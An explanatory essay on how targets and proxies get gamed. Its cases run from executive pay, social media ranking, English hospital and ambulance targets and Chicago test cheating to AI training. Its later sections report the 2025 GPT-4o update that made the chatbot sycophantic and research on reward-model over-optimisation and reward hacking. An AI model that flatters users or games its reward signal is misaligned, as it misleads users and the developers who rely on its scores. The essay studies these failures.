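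The survey asked hypothetical questions, and about a tenth of the people invited answered. Executives have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to sacrifice long-term value, though, so the true figures could well be higher. Later writers often cite the survey for the claim that 78 percent of executives would make that sacrifice to meet earnings targets, but that figure is for smoothing earnings from one period to the next.

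### When a chief executive's shares vest

Evidence on what executives do is harder to get, because a chief executive who sells shares and cuts investment in the same quarter may have received bad news. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, avoided this problem by studying when executives' shares and options vest (become free to sell or exercise). Boards usually set vesting dates several years ahead, so the dates are unlikely to reflect news from the quarter in which they fall. Executives tend to sell when their equity vests, which gives them a reason to care about the share price that quarter.

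A rise of one standard deviation in vesting equity was associated with a fall in the annual growth of research and capital spending equal to 0.2 percent of the firm's assets, or 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets. Firms were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in quarters when more equity vested, and chief executives concentrated their share sales in the days just after the guidance. The firms then tended to beat analysts' forecasts by a narrow margin, but not a wide one.

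The cuts may have been good for the firms. Some chief executives expand their firms wastefully, and a temporary interest in the share price might restrain them. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of a drive for efficiency in the same quarters, such as lower operating costs relative to sales, and found none. They also found a weaker link between vesting and investment in firms with more large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current earnings. Both results make it more likely that chief executives cut worthwhile investment to raise the share price, but the researchers could see only how much firms invested, not whether the lost projects were worth doing. Edmans (2019) repeats in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is difficult to show that such cuts reduce long-term value.

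### Is corporate short-termism overstated?

If firms had been neglecting the future for decades, the damage should be visible by now. Kaplan (2017), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, quotes warnings about short-termism from 1979, 1980 and 1992, yet when he wrote, American profits were near a post-war high as a share of the economy. Venture capital funds, which can wait ten years for a return, should have earned unusually high returns from the good projects that listed companies turned down. Funds raised between 1988 and 1998 did, but returns on later funds have mostly been ordinary. Investors were also paying far more than usual for each dollar of current earnings, which would be odd if they expected growth to suffer.

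Roe tests other predictions in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact*. Corporate spending on research has risen relative to the economy, and long-term borrowing has roughly offset the cash firms spent buying back their own shares. Investment in equipment has fallen, but it has fallen just as much in rich countries where stock markets matter less.

Terry's model in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) suggests how these observations could fit with the evidence from individual firms. In his data, firms that just met analysts' forecasts had research spending growth 4.4 percentage points lower than firms that just missed, and they later filed for patents at a slower rate. He does not claim that meeting a forecast caused the gap, but it is what one would expect if some firms cut research to meet their forecasts.

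In Terry's model, managers enjoy research for its own sake and would do too much of it, so owners use earnings targets to restrain them. The targets raise the average firm's value by about 1 percent. But research also benefits other firms and customers, which the owners ignore. With the targets, the economy grows 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly and welfare is about 1 percent lower. Over 35 years, the slower growth would leave output a little under 2 percent lower, a difference too small to see in a chart of national profits. Returns on venture capital would not rise much either, because the losses fall largely on people who do not own the projects.

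Kaplan and Roe therefore have a good case against the claim that short-termism is crippling the economy. Their evidence is less useful to a board that wants to know whether its own bonus scheme has led the chief executive to cancel good research. Roe accepts that some firms may suffer even if the economy as a whole does not.

On 5 May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed letting listed companies report every six months instead of every three. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), many companies that switch will probably keep releasing important financial information quarterly, at least at first. The pressure of quarterly results may therefore continue even if companies no longer have to report them.

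### What people click on and what they want to see

Social media companies work with much shorter delays. They want people to keep using the service for years, but they rank posts by predicting what each person will click on, reply to or linger over today. Experiments at Twitter found that people spent more time on the service with this ranking than when it showed the newest posts first.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people also preferred the posts that Twitter's ranking put first. In February 2023, for each of 806 American users, they collected the ten posts that the ranking would have shown first and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users read both sets in mixed order and said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

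Overall, users liked the ranked posts slightly better than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18. The ranked posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side. Engagement was a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for politics, where a post that angers readers can hold their attention as well as one they like.

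Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten posts that each reader had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out posts from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty posts per reader to choose from, and the engagement ranking had already picked half of them, so a company with millions to choose from might do better.

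A rating given a minute after reading is itself an early result. The audit compared what people do with what they say, but it did not follow up a year later to test which better predicted whether they were glad to have used Twitter.

### How often the early result has the wrong sign

Some companies have followed users for longer. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, and collects several cases in which the early and late results of an experiment pointed in opposite directions.

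| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent users only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook dropped some measures of quality from its ranking | Impressions rose about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
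| Bing made its search results worse on purpose | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

The specialists nevertheless agreed that such reversals are rare, and that published work exaggerates them because they make interesting reading. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction.

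That is good evidence about the first two months, but a comparison like Netflix's would have missed the two Facebook reversals, which took one and two years to appear. Companies rarely run experiments for that long, and Sigerson and colleagues concede that systematic public evidence is scarce. Reversals seem to be concentrated in changes to content quality and in games that push players hard to spend money, so companies have most reason to wait for late results when testing those kinds of changes.

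### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of how an update made a model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping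 sycophancy in check. It did not report how much the ratings contributed.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before its release, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

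OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to give more weight to testers' judgement, and to let personality or honesty problems block a release even when user trials look good. According to its system card for GPT-5, published that August, the company also scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. This addresses the fault directly, but it also makes the score a target, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model isn't sycophantic than if OpenAI used the score only for testing.

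### Predicting a late result from several early ones

A single early result can mislead, but combining several may be more reliable. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a method for doing this, called the surrogate index, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2026.

Suppose a retail chain wants to know whether a sales bonus for branch managers will raise profit over five years. It first fits a formula that predicts five-year profit from first-year sales growth and customer retention, using old branch records that cover all five years. In this formula, each extra point of sales growth adds $10,000 to predicted profit, and each extra point of retention adds $30,000. The chain then introduces the bonus in a random half of its branches. After a year, sales growth is 4 points higher in those branches than in the rest, and retention is 2 points lower. The higher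 sales growth alone would add $40,000 to predicted profit per branch, but with the lower retention included, the formula predicts $20,000 less profit per branch.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. Assignment to the treatment must be as good as random, which the chain has arranged. The early results must together satisfy Prentice's condition, which means that the bonus affects five-year profit only through first-year sales and retention. The old relationship between early results and profit must also still hold in the branches under test. Adding more early results makes the second assumption more plausible, because the bonus has fewer ways to affect profit that the index misses. It does not address a hidden common cause, such as a prosperous neighbourhood that raises sales, retention and profit together.

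Tests of the method have had mixed results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to estimate a treatment's effect on revenue over 18 months from early data alone. After the first month, the researchers could not distinguish the index's estimates from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. A policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. But Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which forecasts from ordinary records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The specialists at their workshop found it hard to improve on a much simpler surrogate, the early value of the company's long-term goal. They also preferred simple measures because managers stop trusting an index when nobody can explain why it moved.

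An early result becomes a less reliable predictor of a later one once people try to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds, in past experiments, that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. It then sends everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 goes up, but the people in the past experiments had returned for their own reasons, so the increase may not carry over to day 60.

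The same would happen at the retail chain if it paid managers based on the index. A manager could lock customers into one-year contracts and raise retention by 5 points, which the formula values at $150,000. That value was estimated from branches whose customers stayed because they liked the shop, and the locked-in customers may leave as soon as their contracts end. The second assumption fails because the contracts also affect later profit through customers' resentment, which first-year results don't measure. The third fails because retention no longer has the same causes.

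An index can also become a target without anyone gaming it. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, and if they launch whichever changes score best, they will overestimate how good the winners are, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. The calculated margin of error is little help in detecting this, because it doesn't account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

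Sigerson and colleagues conclude that companies have to keep running some long experiments to find out whether an index still works. But companies usually stop a trial early when the first results are clearly bad, so they know more about how well an index predicts the effects of changes that looked good at first than the effects of changes that looked harmful.

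## How people respond to targets in hospitals, schools and firms

People can respond to a target by putting more effort into the work it measures, which may leave less for the rest of the job. They can also game it, for instance by recording results that never happened. Or they can come to treat the number as the goal and forget what it was meant to represent. Each response can raise the number, so the number alone cannot show which has occurred.

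Researchers look for diverted effort in the work that the target leaves out. They test for gaming by looking for patterns that honest work would be unlikely to produce, or by measuring performance again under conditions that nobody can manipulate. It is harder to tell from outside whether people have mistaken the metric for the goal, so researchers study that mostly through experiments.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

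From 1996, English ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of category A calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Few did so until 2002, when the government made the target a main part of its star ratings. Each service received zero to three stars, and the chief executive of a service with none risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compared standards that mattered for the rating with standards that did not.

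| Standard | Weight in the star rating | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | High | 3 of 32 | 26 of 31 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | High | 19 of 32 | 25 of 31 |
| 75% of other calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |
| 95% of other calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Low for most of the period | 13 of 32 | 7 of 31 |

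The last row suggests that services moved some effort away from less urgent calls. Wales had the same eight-minute target for category A calls but no star ratings, and its ambulances reached fewer than 60 percent of those calls in time. The threat to reputations and jobs therefore seems to have mattered more than the target itself.

Some of the English improvement was false. If staff record times honestly, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. Inspectors from the health regulator found services with a spike in calls at eight minutes and a sudden drop just afterwards. They fitted a line to the number of calls at each time between 7:01 and 8:00, extended it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared this with the records. One service had a spike at every minute, but this was innocent, because staff had rounded many of the times to the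 nearest minute.

About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Bevan and Hamblin report that even the largest corrections would have improved performance by at most 6 percent, while the reported gains since 1999 were as large as 20 percent. Most of the recorded improvement was therefore probably real.

The spike test cannot detect every kind of gaming. Services decided for themselves which calls belonged in category A, and the share varied fivefold between them. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if they expected an ambulance to reach it in time, which would not necessarily leave a break in the recorded times at eight minutes. The inspectors found hard evidence of reclassification in only one service. Services did not always stop falsifying records after they were exposed. Wiltshire's control room altered the times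 of nearly 600 category A calls in 2005 and 2006, up to three years after inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

Faster ambulance responses save lives. In Scottish data, 6 percent of cardiac arrest patients reached by ambulance within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. Researchers estimated that reaching them in eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8 and 10 percent. But the chance of survival does not drop suddenly at eight minutes, and staff complained that the eight-minute target counted saving a patient after 8.01 minutes as a failure. Bevan and Hamblin suggest also recording how often patients' hearts start beating again. If response times improved but this figure did not, the reported times would be suspect.

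### Shorter waits for operations

The English government also set a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment and lowered it in steps from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999 but chose not to adopt these targets. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waits changed in the two countries, which removes the effect of any trend they had in common.

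They estimate that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceed, by 55 days. The median did not change significantly. One would expect this pattern from a rule about the longest waits. Hospitals admitted 11 percent more patients for planned treatment. The researchers found no fall in emergency admissions and no sign that hospitals were sending patients home sooner.

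Death rates within 30 days of admission fell in England relative to Scotland, but the targets may not have caused the fall. Within England, hospitals further from meeting the target had no more or fewer deaths than otherwise expected. The evidence that the policy did not increase deaths is stronger than the evidence that it prevented them.

Some hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. Patients whom managers suspended or removed from the list no longer counted towards the target. Compared with a hospital under little pressure (at the 10th percentile), one under heavy pressure (at the 90th) admitted about 400 more patients each quarter, removed about 180 more and suspended about 70 more. Some of the removals may have been legitimate, since waiting lists include people who have died or had treatment elsewhere. But Propper and colleagues could measure outcomes only for patients who were treated,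 so they would have missed anyone who wrongly lost a place on the list and never had the operation.

Comparing England with Wales instead of Scotland also shows a gain in speed. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares England and Wales after 2001, when the main difference between them was what happened to hospitals that missed their targets. An earlier version of the work also found that the English regime reduced waits. The evidence on quality is more mixed. OHE, a British health economics research organisation, reports that shorter waits were associated with higher readmission rates across 161 English hospital trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals).

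Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. New and returning patients needed the same doctors, so the target diverted effort from follow-up care, as economists' models of jobs with several tasks predict.

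This case is consistent with the findings of Propper and colleagues, because 25 people going blind would not show up in a national death rate. Bevan and Hood collected such cases from inquiries and news reports because nobody was systematically auditing the figures. These cases can show that serious harm occurred, but not how common it was. National averages can show whether a policy worked overall, but can miss serious harm in a single clinic.

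### The four-hour emergency target

Hospitals also had to ensure that 98 percent of emergency department patients were admitted, discharged or transferred within four hours. Bevan and Hood report that the proportion staying longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. According to official figures, 96 percent of visits in 2004–05 were within the limit, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said that theirs had been. Some hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff during the government's measurement period. Others kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in.

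Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, searched data from all 155 English hospital trusts for the side effects that critics had predicted. They found that waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of any of these side effects.

Later records show both a distortion and a large benefit. In 2011–13, more than 10 percent of patients left the emergency department in the ten minutes before the four-hour mark, according to a column on VoxEU, an economics site. This spike resembles the one in the ambulance data, but it could come from false records, hurried decisions or useful work done sooner.

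Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the spike to measure the target's effects. They estimated how waits would have been distributed without the target, then compared actual treatment and deaths with those expected under that distribution. The target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes, or 8 percent, and reduced deaths among them by 14 percent within 30 days and 3 percent within a year.

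Doctors also admitted more patients to wards. These extra patients received hardly any treatment there, which suggests that doctors admitted many of them only to end their recorded wait. The admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5 percent. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to find out whether faster treatment or extra admissions had saved lives. Across these groups, the target's effect on deaths varied with how much it changed waits but hardly at all with how much it changed admissions, so faster treatment is the more likely explanation.

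The estimate assumes that staff did not choose which patients to hurry based on something that also affected survival. The researchers checked this against the patient characteristics in the records, but could not check anything doctors noticed but did not write down. An earlier review by Boyle, an emergency physician, *What has the 4-hour access standard achieved?*, found only weak and inconsistent evidence that the standard reduced deaths. The 14 percent figure is therefore less certain than the finding that a target can distort decisions and still help patients.

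### Test scores that overstate learning

A school test samples a few dozen questions from everything pupils should know. Teachers can raise scores by teaching the subject better, or by concentrating on the topics and question formats that tend to appear on the test. Score inflation is the part of a score gain that does not reflect greater learning across the subject. Researchers measure it by comparing results on the test that carries rewards and penalties with results on another test of the same subject that carries none.

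Daniel Koretz, an American education researcher, made several such comparisons. In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded and penalised schools according to their results on a new state test. Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, compared these results with those of a national test that carried no rewards or penalties. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while scores on the national test did not improve. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but roughly four times as much on the state test.

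The two tests covered slightly different material, so some of the gap could reflect real learning of things that were only on Kentucky's test. This is less plausible for reading, because pupils who had become much better readers should have done at least slightly better on another reading test. Kentucky's mathematics results look like a weak Goodhart effect, in which pupils made some real progress but far less than their scores implied.

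A pass mark changes whom teachers help as well as what they teach. Suppose one pupil is two points below the pass mark and another is 30 points below, and an hour of tutoring adds one point to either score. A school judged by its pass rate gains a pass from two hours with the first pupil and nothing from 20 hours with the second. If the government judged the school by its average score, an hour with either pupil would improve the school's result by the same amount.

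Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found this pattern in Chicago after two reforms that judged schools by the number of pupils reaching a set standard. Scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The standard varied by grade and year, and teachers seemed to shift their attention to pupils close to whichever one applied. Another VoxEU column calls it ironic that governments adopted such schemes to copy business while economists were trying to explain why firms so rarely tie pay to objective measures.

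Some teachers went further and cheated. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), examined answers from Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 8 between 1993 and 2000. If a teacher alters answer sheets, scores should jump that year and then rise very little or fall the next, because the pupils have not learned anything extra. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class from 0 to 1 by its gain in each year and calculated (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)². A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71, while a class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.50, which gives 1.15.

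They also looked for strange answers, such as a block of identical responses from many pupils, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Neither strange answers nor odd changes in score prove cheating, but the two are almost unrelated in honest classes. If 5 percent of 1,000 classes have odd changes in score and 5 percent have strange answers, only two or three should have both by chance. If 40 do, cheating probably explains most of them.

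Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classes each year. The true rate is probably higher, because when they tested their method on answers they had altered themselves, it missed many moderate cases. The school system then let them retest some classes under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes they had suspected of cheating, while the other classes kept their gains.

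Cheating also responded to incentives. After Chicago raised the stakes in 1996, particularly for low-achieving pupils, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* describes larger rewards in California, where teachers could receive up to $25,000 in merit pay if their schools made large gains.

### When people mistake the metric for the goal

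Accounting researchers use the term "surrogation" for when people act as if a measure were the thing it was meant to represent. For example, a manager may forget that a customer survey score is not the same as customer satisfaction, whereas a manager who games the survey does so knowing that the two are different.

In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler studied surrogation, the tendency to confuse a strategy with the measures used to track it. Participants in their experiments acted as managers of a firm, and the researchers varied how the managers were paid. Those paid on a single measure of the strategy were more prone to surrogation than those paid on several. One possible reason is that when several imperfect measures sometimes conflict, people notice that none of them is the strategy. In a second paper a year later, the researchers found that people who had helped to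 choose the strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures.

Surrogation is difficult to separate from ordinary self-interest. If a bonus depends on the survey score, a manager who chooses the action that raises it may know that customers would prefer something else. A clean test is to remove the bonus and then have managers choose between a higher score and happier customers. Those who only wanted the money should now choose the customers. Laboratory tasks are also short, whereas a real manager has years to notice that customers are leaving despite excellent scores, or to get used to thinking only about the scores.

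The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related change in *Value Capture* (2024). A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets that version take over their decisions. Someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about steps, or a scholar who wanted to understand something starts to care about citations. Surrogation is a mistake about what a measure represents, so pointing out the gap between the measure and the goal might correct it. This may not work for value capture, because the person's wants have changed and they may see the gap and not mind.

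Nguyen mainly objects that people who adopt a ready-made metric stop adapting their values to their own lives. An institution needs numbers it can collect easily and compare across thousands of people, so it leaves out whatever depends on the individual case. A step counter, for example, does not measure whether its owner enjoys walking or would be better off swimming.

But a simple metric can be worth using despite this drawback. Bevan and Hood note that managers in public services often welcomed targets because their objectives had been conflicting and half-stated, so they would fail whatever they did. Propper and colleagues suggest that waiting-time targets may have given hospital staff a shared mission, because nearly everyone agreed that waits were too long. On this view, people can do more good with a narrow aim than with a broader one that they cannot agree on or act on.

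The four-hour target illustrates both views. A medical student quoted by Gruber and colleagues complained that "patients are referred to by their time" and that managers did not care about a man having a heart attack as long as he left the department. Nguyen could reasonably call this value capture. But Gruber and colleagues also estimate that the target saved lives. The simplified aim was good for patients on average, even if it made some staff think about them in a worse way. Whether the target was worthwhile depends partly on whether one values staff's attitude to patients for its own sake or only for the care it produces.

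### Where targets worked and where they backfired

The more successful targets measured something that people wanted for its own sake. Patients want to wait less, so a hospital that shortens the wait has achieved part of the goal even if it achieves nothing else. A test score matters mostly as a sign of learning, and a school can raise it without giving pupils much that they value. A target that measures something people want can still fail, as it did at the eye clinic, where new patients really were seen sooner.

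Cheating is also easier when the people being judged control the records. Ambulance staff could type in a response time and teachers handled their pupils' answer sheets, so for both, changing the record was easier than doing the work. Researchers exposed the changes only by using data that the cheats had not thought to disguise. Hospitals also reported their own waiting times. Bevan and Hood describe spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, in which auditors found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. They think such findings raise serious questions about the reliability of the reported figures.

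Spare capacity also helps, as models of limited resources predict. English hospitals received more money during these years, and Propper and colleagues think this made it easier to reorganise services. Their estimates hold after adjusting for spending, so money alone does not explain the shorter waits. Hospitals may also create capacity in response to a target. Friedman and Kelman (2007), in *Effort as Investment*, found that temporary incentives improved British hospitals' performance before, during and after the incentive period, with little neglect of other work. This makes sense if hospitals had invested in better ways of working.

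The timetable for waiting times probably helped as well. The government announced in advance that the limit would fall every year, so hospitals gained little by keeping patients waiting just under the current limit when they would exceed the next one. It also did not base each new limit on a hospital's recent performance. Bevan and Hood contrast this kind of target with the Soviet practice of raising next year's quota after a good year, under which a sensible factory director exceeded the plan by 5 percent but never by 25.

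People disagree most about penalties. Bevan and Hamblin argue that a rating has to threaten reputations to have any effect, and they point to Wales, which lowered its ambulance targets after missing them. In *On targets*, the Health Foundation advises policymakers to rely less on penalties and more on helping local services improve. The English results support Bevan and Hamblin on whether penalties work, but Chicago's teachers cheated more when the stakes rose. A government that raises the penalty for missing a target should therefore expect to spend more on checking the figures.

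None of these studies changed one condition at a time, so they cannot show how much each condition contributed. The hospital targets combined strong penalties, extra money, wide public support and a fixed timetable, so a government that copied only the penalties might get much less of the benefit.

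## How harm grows with optimisation in AI training, and where to stop

AI developers can save copies of a model throughout training and test each one to see where optimisation starts to do harm. This is close to running the same school reform at twenty different strengths, which a government cannot do. The developers' experiments show how performance on the broader goal changes as they optimise the proxy harder.

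### Training a model on a score

The developer starts with a language model that already writes fluent replies. The model writes two replies to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people would pick. The reward model can then score any reply, and its score is the proxy for how good the reply is.

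In best-of-*n* sampling, the original model writes *n* replies to each question and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. After many rounds, the model may regularly write replies that it would almost never have written at the start. For mathematics and code, the score often comes from an automatic checker, such as tests that a program has to pass. For other work, it may come from a grader with a list of criteria.

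Researchers often measure optimisation pressure by how far a model's replies have moved from those of the starting model, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They divide each reply's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, take the natural logarithm, and average over the replies the trained model gives. If the starting model gave a particular reply 1 percent of the time and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-*n* sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100 replies.

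### A curve that rises and falls

Having people judge replies at every level of optimisation is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the goal. The researchers used the gold model to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. As they optimised each proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

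The gain in the gold score over the starting model followed *d*(*a* − *bd*) with best-of-*n* sampling and *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) with reinforcement learning, where *d* is the square root of the divergence. In both formulas, *a* sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and *b* sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels that improvement.

The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, it peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies.

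| Replies per question | Distance *d* | Gain on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

A developer who stopped at 100 replies would get 94 percent of the maximum gain with a fourteenth of the computing. The curve is also flat enough near the top that a poor estimate of *b* would lose little of the gain. If *b* were really 0.16, the peak would be at about 47,000 replies, but stopping at 1,400 would still give 96 percent of the maximum gain.

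The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, with its gain returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice for best-of-*n* sampling. Reinforcement learning also needs far more divergence to reach the same proxy score, so *d* is not a useful measure for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

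The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

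If the proxy's errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy instead of falling. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors follow a different distribution or another mechanism is also involved.

### The comparison with overfitting

Overfitting, long known to statisticians, follows a similar curve. A model that learns from a sample of data first picks up patterns that hold generally, then quirks of that sample. Its error on the sample keeps falling while its error on new data starts to rise. The standard precaution is to set some data aside and stop training when the model's error on that data starts to rise.

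A reward model also learns from a limited sample, and a chatbot trained hard enough on the model's score will exploit chance patterns in that sample. This explains why more data helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

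*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a formula for the best achievable performance. It grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence the developer allows. Allowing more divergence stops helping once *K* passes a level set by log *M*, and doubling that level requires squaring the number of comparisons. The formula very closely fitted the results of experiments with a much larger gold model, of 70 billion parameters.

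Over-optimisation differs from overfitting in that held-out data can fail to reveal it. In ordinary overfitting, held-out data come from the same source as the cases the model will later be used on, so they give a fair test. Held-out human ratings test only whether the reward model predicts ratings. If raters like flattery, a flattering chatbot will do well on those ratings too, and collecting more of them will not help. Experiments with a gold model leave this problem out because they define the goal as whatever the gold model scores highly, so they probably make over-optimisation look easier to fix than it is.

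### Why the goal turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same curve in small simulated worlds, such as a grid on which an agent moves towards an exit. In each world they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the goal, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. Across 30,400 data points, the score on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The rate for real AI systems could be higher or lower, because developers do not choose proxies at random and the systems act in far larger worlds.

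The researchers explain the drop with geometry. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction through it. Training moves the behaviour in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side of the solid, and then along that side.

Optimising a proxy can start to hurt the goal when something blocks the way. Suppose a walker's goal is to get as far north as possible, but the proxy rewards going north-east. At first, every 10 kilometres north-east takes the walker 7.1 kilometres further north. Then the walker meets a wall that runs east-south-east. Following it for 10 kilometres takes the walker 3.8 kilometres towards the north-east, so the proxy keeps rising, but also 3.8 kilometres back south. Without the wall, the walker could have kept going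 north-east and gained on both measures.

Training is less likely to reduce performance on the goal when the proxy is closer to it, because fewer of the available directions improve the proxy while moving away from the goal. Longer training makes a loss more likely because the steepest gains on the proxy come first. Each later stage moves at a wider angle to the direction that most improves the proxy, and so is more likely to lead away from the goal.

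### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never worsen performance on the goal. They want to rule out reward hacking, where an AI system gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

In one example, a household values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If it rewards its robot only for cleaning the attic, the robot will choose the attic over the other two rooms combined, even though the household would be better off with those two clean. If it rewards the robot for both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone.

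That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the goal, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the goal. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can mix its behaviours in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every behaviour the same score.

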